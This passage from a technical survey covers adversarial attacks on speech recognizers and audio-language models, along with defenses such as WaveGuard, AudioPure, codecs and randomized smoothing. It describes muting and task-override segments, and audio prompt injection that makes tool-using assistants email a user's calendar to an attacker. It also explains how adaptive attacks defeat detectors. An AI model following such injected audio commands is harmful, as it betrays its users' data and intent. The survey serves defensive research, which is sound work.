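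The segment's energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so it probably sounds like a brief burst of static. Raina and colleagues judged it imperceptible based on its short length and low volume, not a listening test. Someone could use such a sound to get hateful speech past automatic moderation or to prevent a private recording from being transcribed. In a long file, one segment at the start would presumably block transcription of only the first 30 seconds.

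### Turning transcription into translation

In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used the same method to override the task token. They set the medium model to transcribe and looked for a segment that made it translate instead. To get target texts, they ran the model in translation mode on the training recordings. They then adjusted the segment to make those translations as likely as possible in transcription mode.

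The table shows the results for French speech. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, and higher is better.

| Whisper's setting | Segment | Largest sample | English output | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | None | – | 0% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 43% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62% | 11.0 |
| Transcribe | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98% | 17.5 |
| Translate | None | – | 100% | 17.4 |

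With the strongest segment, the translations were as good as those from the proper setting. But that segment was allowed sample values up to 2.0, and ordinary audio samples don't go beyond 1. Saving it to a normal file or playing it aloud would clip any values beyond that range, and the paper does not report whether the segment would still work. The quiet segment that could silence Whisper almost every time changed the task in fewer than half of cases.

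For each recording, the attack either worked completely or not at all. A weak segment switched the output entirely to English for some recordings and left it in French for the rest, probably because text that begins in English tends to continue in English.

Segments computed for German, Russian and Korean also produced English more than 95% of the time, but the translations were worse than in the proper setting. For German, the BLEU score was 13.0 instead of 18.9. The translations were worse partly because the model added words nobody had said, apparently because it interpreted the segment itself as speech. In 167 Russian recordings, the translation began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one recording without the attack.

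### Why a segment fits only one model

Computing these segments requires full access to the model. An attacker can easily get this if a service runs a published version of Whisper unchanged, but has to know which version. When Raina and colleagues tried the segment for the tiny model on the base, small and medium models, it silenced none of the recordings. The segment for the medium model also failed on all the smaller ones.

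They suggest that this is because the end-of-text token has no real sound. Every model has to associate "zoo" with roughly the same noise, but nothing in the training data ties end-of-text to any particular one. To test the idea, they measured how similar each token's internal representation was to those of ordinary words in the same model. In the English-only models, the position of end-of-text relative to those words varied more from model to model than that of a typical word.

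This explanation fits the multilingual models less well. By the same measure, the tiny and medium models are at least as similar on end-of-text as on ordinary words, yet neither model's segment worked on the other.

Training one segment on several models at once helped only partly. A segment trained on the tiny, base and small English-only models silenced tiny and base about 99% of the time but never silenced small. Adding the medium model gave a segment that worked on tiny and medium but not on base or small. A service could exploit this limitation by comparing transcripts from several models, though this would take more computation.

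The later GhostPrefix results suggest that attackers can build such sounds for many model designs, even if each sound works only on the model it was made for.

### Predicting the speaker's next words

A sound that comes before the speech can be the same for everyone. A perturbation tailored to live speech is harder, because the attacker has to compute it before hearing the words it will cover. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, used a language model to guess those words. Their attack works in four steps:

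1. Record the first one to four seconds of speech and transcribe them.
2. Have Llama 3, a public language model, predict what the speaker will say next.
3. Give the recording, the transcript and the prediction to a small network that generates a perturbation in a single pass.
4. Play the perturbation over the next three seconds of speech.

The generator learned to cause errors in wav2vec 2.0, which normally has a word error rate of 2%. Xie and colleagues digitally mixed in the perturbation at a tenth of the speech's amplitude (an SNR of 20 dB). Their best result was an error rate of 35.6%, compared with 12.2% for an earlier live-speech attack that used only the sound.

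That result assumes the computation takes no time, but it takes about 0.66 seconds, nearly all of it for the language model. The next table shows the reported word error rates for different delays between the recording and the perturbation, averaged over the four recording lengths.

| Delay | Sound only | Sound, transcript and predicted words | Sound, transcript and actual words |
|---|---|---|---|
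| None | 15.6% | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.5 s | 17.1% | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| 1.0 s | 14.2% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

Only the one-second delay is long enough for the computation, and at that delay the text adds about three percentage points. A faster language model could recover some of the lost advantage.

It is also unclear how much the prediction itself contributes. Without a delay, the actual next words helped much less than the predicted ones, although they should help more if knowing the next words were what mattered. The sound-only version lacks both the prediction and the transcript of what the speaker has already said, so the gain could come largely from the transcript.

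Xie and colleagues found that perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, HuBERT, had little effect on the small version of Whisper. Its word error rate stayed within about 1.5 points of the normal 4%. A universal perturbation and a version of the attack that used the correct transcript also failed, although perturbations did transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

Xie and colleagues give three possible reasons why the attack failed on Whisper, but did not test them separately. Whisper's decoder acts partly as a language model, so it can fill in a damaged stretch from the words around it. Its encoder also has access to clean speech on both sides of the three damaged seconds, and it works from a spectrogram, while the other two models process the raw waveform. The failure is little evidence that Whisper resists attacks designed for it, since Olivier and Raj caused many errors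 in the same model with a perturbation a tenth as strong, using its gradients and the whole recording.

### When the audio feeds a language model

An audio-language model connects an audio encoder to a large language model. Most designs convert the encoder's output into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text, while others turn the sound into tokens from a fixed list. The model responds to a typed or spoken instruction from the user, and some models can also use tools such as web search or email. A manipulated recording can therefore affect the model's answers and tool use as well as transcripts.

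*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applied the muting attack to two audio-language models. One was Qwen2-Audio, which combines the encoder of Whisper's large model with a language model about nine times the size of Whisper medium. A 0.64-second segment never silenced Qwen2-Audio, but a 3.2-second segment almost always did. The longer segment also worked on at least 97% of LibriSpeech recordings when the user asked for a translation or the speaker's gender instead of a transcript.

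The 3.2-second segment silenced the other model, IBM's Granite-Speech, in 98.5% of cases with greedy decoding but only 46% with beam search, which by default favoured longer answers.

A different segment overrode the written instruction. When Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, the segment made it transcribe the English instead, with a word error rate of 6.3%, close to the 5.2% it achieves when asked for a transcript. The segment had the same effect when they asked for a Chinese translation, although Chinese had not been used to train the segment.

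Ma and colleagues also trained segments to silence the model only for certain speakers. One suppressed 92.2% of women's recordings and 14.7% of men's. Another suppressed 85.4% of English recordings and none of the Chinese ones. These segments exploit the model's ability to distinguish voices and languages. An operator who tests such a system only with speakers the segment doesn't target might find nothing unusual.

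The attacker may not need access to the language model at all. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, point out that many products may combine a public encoder with a secret language model. They synthesized a spoken command and computed the encoder's output for it, h₁, …, h_L. They then looked for one perturbation δ that gives almost any recording x a similar output, e₁, …, e_L:

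minimize the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, hᵢ) over all positions i and recordings x, subject to the largest sample of δ ≤ 0.02

If this succeeds, the language model receives nearly the same input as if someone had spoken the command. KenKu works similarly, but it matches simple acoustic features and needs a new perturbation for each song.

Ziv and colleagues computed perturbations for "Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" and "I will delete your data", and tested them on Qwen2-Audio with speech from three collections. The average success rates for the phrases ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%. Success meant the model transcribed the exact phrase, not that it carried out a command. The tests covered only one model, so they don't show that one perturbation would work on every product with the same encoder.

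### Recordings that take over an assistant

In the most realistic scenario, a user asks an assistant about a recording that someone else supplied, such as a video or a meeting. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can alter this recording but doesn't know what the user will ask. The perturbation makes the model include text chosen by the attacker in its answer, such as a false statement, a link or a command to use a tool.

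To make the perturbations work on unknown questions, they minimized the average loss over 100 sample instructions. They also added a penalty when the model gave the recording too little attention, meaning the weight it places on each part of its input when producing the next token. In tests on one model, perturbations computed for a single pair of instructions worked on new instructions 18% to 65% of the time, compared with more than 77% for those computed for many instructions. The attention penalty raised the success rate by up to 14 percentage points.

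Chen and colleagues disguised the perturbation as an echo. They divided the recording into 0.2-second pieces and convolved each with a short echo pattern, starting from a real room impulse response and adjusting the patterns by gradient descent. The average SNR was 28.6 to 30 dB, but they measured it against a copy of the recording with natural reverberation. The figure therefore excludes the reverberation, which a listener who knows the original could notice.

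The tests covered 13 open models and used instructions that were not part of the search. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The main exception was SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%, probably because it represents sound with only 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for fine adjustments.

Three of the models could use tools. The perturbation made them search the web, download a file, or read the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. The calendar attack worked in 95% of cases on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but 59% on Voxtral Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

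The attack succeeds less often in longer recordings. On the smallest model, a 15-second altered passage succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Doubling the altered passage to 30 seconds raised the success rate in the ten-minute recording to 89%.

### Commercial models and loudspeakers

Chen and colleagues computed their recordings using the public versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, then sent them to commercial voice models from Microsoft and Mistral.

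| Result the attacker wants | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Including a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Unauthorized use of a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates cover only examples that had already worked on the public version, so they overstate what an attacker would achieve with untested ones. The first two services also run close relatives of the models used to compute the attack. Voxtral Small is the best test of transfer because, although it shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini, it has a different and much larger language model. The attack still worked fairly often when exact wording mattered little, but rarely when the model had to reproduce a precise link.

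All these attacks on audio-language models used digital files. Ziv and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Sadasivan and colleagues that played background noise through a loudspeaker to mix with the user's speech. The noise either injected general commands or degraded the answers, but according to Ziv and colleagues, it gave little control over the exact text. The *Sirens' Whisper* attack also works through the air but delivers real spoken prompts.

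Attackers also use audio to make models produce content that their safety training is meant to prevent, an area that Wen and colleagues survey.

Audio can mislead these models even without a perturbation. In tests reported in *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a speaker in the recording mentioned a sound that never occurred, for example by asking whether that was a car horn. Qwen2.5-Omni wrongly accepted that the sound was there in 95% of cases, compared with 28% when the false claim appeared only in the written question. Anyone can record such a sentence without access to the model, but a listener would hear it too.

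## Defenses and the adaptive attacks that test them

Many adversarial examples are so fragile that faint random noise makes them fail, so stopping them is weak evidence that a defense works. The informative test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defense and computes the perturbation against the defended system.

Researchers find it hard to test their own defenses well with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 published defenses, 12 for image classifiers and one for speech recognition. Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 defenses using only well-known techniques. The earlier attacks had often stopped after too few steps, left out part of the defense, or minimized a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded.

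Testing an attack with no limit on the added noise exposes some of these mistakes. The attack should then always succeed, because the attacker could drown out the recording with a spoken version of the target. A success rate below 100% means that something is wrong with the attack.

### Getting a gradient through the defense

Suppose the defense applies a function g to every recording before the recognizer transcribes it. The attacker then minimizes L(g(x + δ), t) instead of L(x + δ, t), so the gradient must also pass through g. If g is a filter or a neural network, backpropagation usually works. If g includes random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as attackers do with simulated rooms.

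Some functions have no useful gradient. Suppose a function rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256. Samples of 300 and 310 both become 256, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can apply the real rounding but compute the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression. If this gradient indicates that a higher value would help the attack, the search raises the sample a little at each step until it passes 384 and rounds to 512. This method is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

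A weak defense can look nearly perfect if its gradients, even when exact, don't help an attacker. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed an image compression network called Hyperprior in front of a classifier and attacked the combination with exact gradients. The classifier's accuracy stayed at about 79%, as if there had been no attack. Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers made almost no difference to this attack, which confirms that they carried no useful information. When the researchers instead used gradients from a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 1%.

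### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

A detector leaves the recording unchanged and decides whether to trust its transcript. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known detector for speech recognition. The detector transcribes the first part of a recording, usually the first half, and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. For ordinary speech the two should nearly match. An adversarial perturbation works across all the frames together, so it may fail when half of them are missing.

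For example, a recognizer transcribed one recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". An attack changed the full transcript to "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the recognizer then transcribed the first half as "he goes cancer".

Yang and colleagues measured the detector by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a random adversarial example a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary recording. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector reached 0.93 on LibriSpeech and 0.94 on Common Voice. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville" (2019)*, which introduced the attack that removes faint components of speech, called the detection method "light-weight, simple and highly effective".

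Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat it. Perturbing only the first half of a recording worked in 2% of cases, and joining two separately computed halves never worked. Their best attack simultaneously minimized the loss for the whole recording and for its first half, which lowered the AUC to 0.61. But when the defender cut the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length, the AUC was 0.89, so they concluded that the method was resistant.

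Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because these attacks had no limit on the noise and still failed. They used almost the same loss:

L(x + δ, t) + L((x + δ)_pre, t_pre)

Here (x + δ)_pre is the first part of the recording and t_pre is the beginning of the target. They used the beginning of the target rather than of the current transcript because the current transcript is wrong for most of the search, which would make the two terms conflict. To handle random cuts, they required the attack to succeed at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording simultaneously.

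Every example produced the target and passed the detector. The median size of the largest change to a sample rose by only 1 dB, from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale. The attack therefore breaks this defense, and choosing the cut at random added almost no protection.

### Comparing transcripts before and after a transformation

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, proposed a detector that transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation g. If the two transcripts differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm. They tested five transformations:

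- **Filtering** weakens very low and very high frequencies.
- **Rounding** reduces each sample from 16 bits to 6, which leaves only 64 possible values.
- **Resampling** lowers the sampling rate and then restores it by interpolation.
- **Mel inversion** reduces the sound to 80 mel bands, discards the phase and estimates a new waveform from what is left.
- **Linear predictive coding (LPC)** describes each short window by a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then rebuilds the speech by sending random noise through that filter.

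The four attacks tested were easy to detect when they were not adapted to the defense. Detection accuracy was 95% or higher for the targeted attacks and 83% to 92% for a universal perturbation. Even the examples that Qin and colleagues designed for simulated rooms usually changed enough to be detected.

The adaptive attacker wants both transcripts to be the target t, and so minimizes

c‖δ‖² + L(x + δ, t) + L(g(x + δ), t)

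with a limit on the largest sample of δ. Hussain and colleagues treated filtering and rounding as if they had changed nothing when computing the gradient. This did not work for mel inversion and LPC, so they wrote differentiable versions of both. The table shows the results on DeepSpeech. The level is that of the perturbation's peak relative to the speech's peak.

| Transformation | Perturbation level | Exact target, original | Exact target, transformed | Detector's AUC |
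|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | −45 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | −44 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding | −37 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Resampling | −33 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | −29 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | −29 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion, higher limit | −15 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC, higher limit | −17 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

The first three transformations are broken as defenses. An AUC below 0.5 means that adversarial examples score as less suspicious than ordinary speech. Rounding, for instance, usually left the transcripts of adversarial examples unchanged but sometimes changed those of genuine recordings.

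Mel inversion and LPC forced the attacker to use a much louder perturbation, with a peak of 15% to 18% of the speech's peak. At −29 dB, the attack on mel inversion produced the target transcription for only 34% of the original recordings, while an attack on an undefended model reaches 100% with a perturbation about 16 dB quieter. This is good evidence that the two defenses make the attack harder, but a quieter perturbation may be enough to defeat them, because the search may not have found the best compromise between its two goals in 5,000 steps.

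The detector also adds computing time. DeepSpeech needed 2.5 seconds per recording on an ordinary processor, and mel inversion took another 0.6 seconds. The second transcription doubles the recognizer's work, although it can run in parallel. A product used mostly by honest people needs a threshold that produces very few false alarms. Hussain and colleagues found that mel inversion caught the most attacks at such thresholds.

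### Disagreement among several recognizers

An adversarial example that makes one speech recognizer output the attacker's chosen transcript rarely does the same to a separately trained one, so a service could run several recognizers and distrust a recording if their transcripts differ. A version that needs fewer resources runs one model at several levels of numerical precision. Changing only the precision stopped most of Pizarro and colleagues' adversarial examples from working against a CTC model.

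An adaptive attacker adds up the losses of all the models:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · (L₁(x + δ, t) + … + L_M(x + δ, t))

A detector that only compared transcripts from Kaldi and DeepSpeech would have accepted the songs with which Yuan and colleagues fooled both.

Tests of ensembles on images are also discouraging. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defense that took a majority vote among three image classifiers, one at full precision and two that stored their numbers in 2 to 4 bits. They averaged the three models' probabilities and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which lowered accuracy to 1.5%. Another ensemble, trained to make its members disagree about the wrong labels, had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Larger steps alone lowered this to 26%, 250 steps to 10%, and repeated runs combined with a second type of attack to 0%.

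A speech ensemble might do better, since an attacker has to make every model output the same whole sentence. Nobody has established how much louder the perturbation must be to do this against a varied set of modern recognizers. The models should at least differ in their training, because Olivier and colleagues found that targeted examples transfer well between self-supervised models.

No detector fully solves the problem of untargeted attacks, because someone who wants to keep a conversation out of a transcript succeeds whether the service transcribes it wrongly or detects the attack and rejects the recording.

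### Removing the perturbation by filtering or compression

Cleaning methods process every recording and transcribe only the processed version. They are appealing because the recognizer needs no retraining, and *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) lists several studies that proposed MP3 compression as a cleaning method. These methods are easier to attack than WaveGuard because only one transcript has to match the target.

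Simple filters fail against adaptive attacks. Yang and colleagues adapted their attacks to resampling, median smoothing and rounding, and succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases. However, these attacks required louder perturbations. On LibriSpeech, the perturbation level rose from −36 dB to −21 dB for resampling and to −11 dB for rounding to multiples of 256.

The level for rounding is high mostly because the attack built its perturbation from multiples of 256, which rounding leaves intact. Hussain and colleagues beat a coarser rounding, with steps of about 1,024, at −37 dB. Their search could use small changes to push samples already near a rounding boundary across it. The datasets differ, but the 26 dB gap shows how much a poorly designed attack can overstate the strength of a defense.

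Neural audio codecs seem more promising. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, and the codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. For example, if an encoded value is 7.3 and the nearest entries are 7 and 8, the codec stores 7, so a perturbation that changes 7.3 to 7.4 disappears. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, a third approximates the error after that, and so on. More codebooks preserve the speech better, but they can also preserve the perturbation.

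*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* compares neural codecs with two conventional ones, MP3 and Opus. The table shows word error rates for the base versions of two recognizers after an untargeted attack that does not account for the codec and changes each sample by at most 0.1% of full scale.

| Processing | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
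| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Without an attack or a codec, the error rates are 5.3% and 3.9%. wav2vec 2.0 did worse with MP3 or Opus than with no defense, because at such low bit rates these codecs damage the speech itself.

The study then attacked the codecs adaptively, at first by computing the gradient as if the codec left the audio unchanged. With a noise limit five times as large, Whisper's error rate behind each neural codec was only about 7%, lower than in the table. An attacker who knows the defense and can add more noise should do at least as well, so this attack was clearly failing.

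A better attack replaces the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries, with each weight proportional to exp(−distance²/τ). For the value 7.3, with entries 7 and 8 only and τ = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the average is 7.40. Raising the value to 7.4 raises the average to 7.45, so the attack has a gradient to follow. The search gradually lowers τ to 0.1, where the average for 7.3 is 7.02, close to the codec's real output of 7. The final test always uses the real codec.

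This attack caused many more errors at small and medium numbers of codebooks and largely removed the advantage of a medium number. The study used one fixed schedule for τ, so a tuned attack might cause more errors. It also tested only untargeted attacks. Neural codecs may still make it hard to make the recognizer output a chosen sentence, but no adaptive result confirms this.

### When the cleaned version looks natural

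The experiments in *Keep It Real* suggest that a compressor's realism provides some protection. Realistic compressors replace lost detail with plausible inventions, such as leaves on a tree, so that their output resembles a natural image. Räber and colleagues compared a compressor at two realism settings and allowed each pixel to change by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

| Realism | No attack | 10 attack steps | 400 attack steps |
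|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46% | 16% | 8% |
| High | 62% | 36% | 19% |

The figures are the classifier's accuracy. High realism helped in every column, and gradient masking does not seem to be the reason. With this compressor, attacks using exact gradients worked better than attacks using an imitation network's gradients, the opposite of what happened with Hyperprior.

The defense is still weak at 400 steps, where the classifier mislabels four out of five images. Accuracy fell by almost half between 10 and 400 steps, and most of the paper's comparisons use only 10. Adding the compressor to adversarially trained classifiers lowered their accuracy.

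All these experiments used images. A speech codec that generates plausible detail might offer similar protection, but it could also generate a plausible but wrong consonant, which matters more in a transcript than a small invented detail does in a photograph.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. AudioPure, described by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, uses one to clean recordings. It first adds noise to the recording it receives:

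noisy recording = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is random noise and a is slightly below 1. The noise drowns out the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes both. AudioPure uses 3 of the model's 200 steps. More steps could remove louder perturbations but would also lose more of the speech.

The attacker can differentiate through all of this. Storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, so Wu and colleagues recomputed them backwards from the output while calculating the gradient. They also averaged over the random noise, but this barely changed the outcome. The table shows the accuracy of a model that recognizes the ten spoken digits. The white-box attacks ran for 100 steps and limited either the perturbation's largest sample or its total energy.

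| Defense | No attack | Limit on largest sample | Limit on total energy | FakeBob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

This is one of the more careful evaluations of an audio defense, and AudioPure reduces accuracy only slightly. However, the attacks could change each audio sample by at most 0.2% of full scale. When that limit was eight times as large, accuracy fell to 53% after 10 attack steps. The task was also to choose among ten digits, which is much easier than transcribing a sentence.

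The method's record on images is another reason for caution. According to Räber and colleagues, a later attack defeated the image purifier that AudioPure adapts. In their own small test, they fooled an improved version of that purifier in about 72% of cases.

### Making the attacker audible

*Dompteur* (2021) describes a defense with a more modest goal, which is to make adversarial examples audible to people rather than eliminate them. Before transcription, the defense computes the masking threshold for every frequency and moment and removes any sound below that threshold. It also removes frequencies outside the main range of speech. The recognizer, a Kaldi-style hybrid model, trains on speech processed the same way, so it learns to transcribe speech without the inaudible parts.

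The defender can also raise the threshold by a fixed margin. Where the masking threshold is 23 dB, for example, a 10 dB margin means a perturbation must exceed 33 dB to get through.

An attacker who accounts for the filter when searching for a perturbation can still produce a chosen transcript, but the perturbation has to be above the masking threshold. In listening tests, people could clearly hear these perturbations. The defense therefore removes the advantage of attacks that hide below the threshold, like those of Schönherr and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues.

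A defense that forces attacks to be audible helps much less against attacks that are audible anyway, such as commands hidden in songs or short sounds disguised as birdsong. It also doesn't help if no one listens to the recording, as when a service transcribes millions of uploaded videos.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the recognizer itself. At each training step, the defender attacks the current model and then trains it to transcribe the altered recordings correctly. If θ stands for the model's weights, the goal is to

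minimize over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ within the limit

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because ten attack steps per training step require ten extra passes through the network. Training against slow targeted attacks with thousands of steps is infeasible. Robustness also depends on the attack used in training. In the digit test, a model trained on perturbations with a limit on the largest sample did worse against an attack that limited total energy instead. Tramèr and colleagues add that a model trained against a weak attack will not resist a stronger one.

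*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests four variants of adversarial training on Whisper-small, along with several of the other defenses. VMI-FGSM is an attack related to PGD and designed to transfer between models. The precision vote combines the outputs of one model run at several levels of precision. The figures are word error rates on English speech.

| Attack | No defense | Adversarial training | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Precision vote |
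|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 78.3% |
| Muting segment | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 79.5% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

Adversarial training worsened performance on clean speech by only about one percentage point. The results against PGD look excellent, but the attacker computed every example on the undefended Whisper-small and then tried it on the defended version, so none of these attacks was adaptive.

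The muting segment shows why defenses need to be tested against adaptive attacks. It works only on the model it was made for, so any change to the weights or the sound can disable it. A low-pass filter reduced its error rate to 7.5%, but this doesn't show that the filter is a strong defense, because a real attacker would compute a new segment for the defended model.

The defenses did poorly against the feature-vocoder attack even when the attack was not adapted to them. Adversarial training prepares a model for small changes to the waveform, but this attack rebuilds the whole waveform from altered speech features. AudioPure removes faint noise, but this attack adds no separate noise. The precision vote hardly helped against the strongest untargeted attacks, probably because copies of one model tend to get the same recordings wrong.

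### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

All the results so far depend on which attacks researchers have tried. Randomized smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee. The defender adds different normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy and takes the most common label.

Suppose the winning label has a probability p above one half. Then no perturbation can change the result if its total size, ‖δ‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared samples), is below

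R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. Spread over the 16,000 samples of a one-second clip, an R of 0.64 allows a typical change of about 0.5% of full scale per sample. The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, because a small perturbation only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so most of the copies the model might receive stay the same.

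A drawback of randomized smoothing is that the added noise can be much louder than the speech. Speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 1,000 on the 16-bit scale has an amplitude of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 is about 24 dB louder. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each clip to measure the share of spoken digits for which the smoothed model was correct and provably stayed correct.

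| Model | R = 0 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 30% | 21% | 12% | 4% |
| Classifier trained on noisy speech | 49% | 39% | 33% | 14% |
| Classifier with diffusion denoising | 45% | 40% | 35% | 21% |

Even with no perturbation (R = 0), fewer than half the digits were right.

The guarantee is also harder to apply to transcripts, because it requires one output to occur more than half the time. If each word in a 15-word sentence independently has a 95% chance of being unchanged by the noise, the whole sentence is unchanged only 46% of the time. The defender could vote on each word separately, but the transcripts differ in length, so software must first match up their words. The simple guarantee does not cover that step.

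Olivier and Raj tested smoothing on Whisper base with much weaker noise. The table shows word error rates without an attack and under untargeted PGD at two signal-to-noise ratios.

| Defensive noise | No attack | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Smoothing with σ = 0.02 prevented most of the errors under attack but nearly tripled the error rate on clean speech. Stronger noise was worse in every column. For speech with an amplitude of 1,000, even σ = 0.02 gives an SNR of only about 4 dB, so the defender adds far more noise than the attacker does.

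Olivier and Raj present this as a brief check. They do not mention averaging the attack's gradient over the random noise, as an adaptive attacker would, or calculate a guarantee for the transcripts, so the 35.6% is best read as a lower estimate of the damage an attacker could cause.

### Broken defenses and open cases

A defense is broken if an adaptive attack gets past it with a perturbation hardly louder than the attack would need without the defense. By that standard, temporal dependency and filtering have clearly failed. Rounding and resampling also fail, because attackers beat them with perturbations no louder than the average in Carlini and Wagner's original attack. The other defenses either force the attacker to use a louder perturbation or have not yet been tested convincingly.

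| Defense | Best evidence so far | Test still needed |
|---|---|---|
| WaveGuard with mel inversion or LPC | Attack needs a peak 28–30 dB higher | A stronger search, and newer recognizers |
| *Dompteur* | Adaptive perturbations become audible | End-to-end recognizers |
| Several different recognizers | Chosen transcripts rarely transfer | A joint attack on all of them |
| Neural codecs | Large gains shrink under a codec-aware attack | Adaptive targeted attacks |
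| AudioPure | 84% accuracy on digits under adaptive attack | Adaptive attacks on full transcripts |
| Adversarial training of Whisper | Resists most transferred waveform attacks | Attacks computed on the trained model |
| Randomized smoothing of Whisper | Error rate under attack falls from 90.3% to 35.6% | Attacks averaged over the noise |

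## Perturbations that protect speech from machines

Speakers can also add a perturbation δ to their speech to disrupt machines that process it without permission. The target can be an eavesdropper's speech recognizer, a speaker identification system or a voice cloner. People should still understand the words and, in most cases, recognize the voice.

Protecting speech is easier than many attacks in one respect, because the speaker usually needs only a wrong output, not a chosen one. But the speaker has to choose a perturbation before knowing which models and cleaning methods it will face, whereas Tramèr and colleagues could study 13 finished defenses before computing perturbations against them. Someone who posts a protected recording can't change it afterwards, so a new version of the protection helps only new recordings. An adversary can keep a copy of the old one, try one cleaning method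 after another and wait for better models.

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary who has only the protected recording and doesn't know how the speaker protected it. The adversary may still hear artifacts or notice that the first clone sounds wrong, then clean the recording and try again. The speaker doesn't see these attempts and so can't tell whether the protection still works.

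### Jamming a recognizer in the room

Live speech leaves no time to compute a perturbation for words already spoken. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, therefore trained a network g to produce the sound in advance. It takes the last two seconds of speech and outputs half a second of sound, which a loudspeaker plays half a second later. If r is the length of the sound and d the delay, training looks for the network that will

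maximize the average of L(xₜ + g(xₜ₋ᵣ₋d), yₜ), subject to the largest sample of g's output ≤ 0.8% of the speech's peak

Here xₜ is the speech up to time t, yₜ is its correct transcript and L is the recognizer's loss. The network learns to produce a sound that causes errors across the many ways the sentence might continue, without predicting the words. Producing the sound took 0.014 seconds, while projected gradient descent (PGD) took more than three seconds for two seconds of speech.

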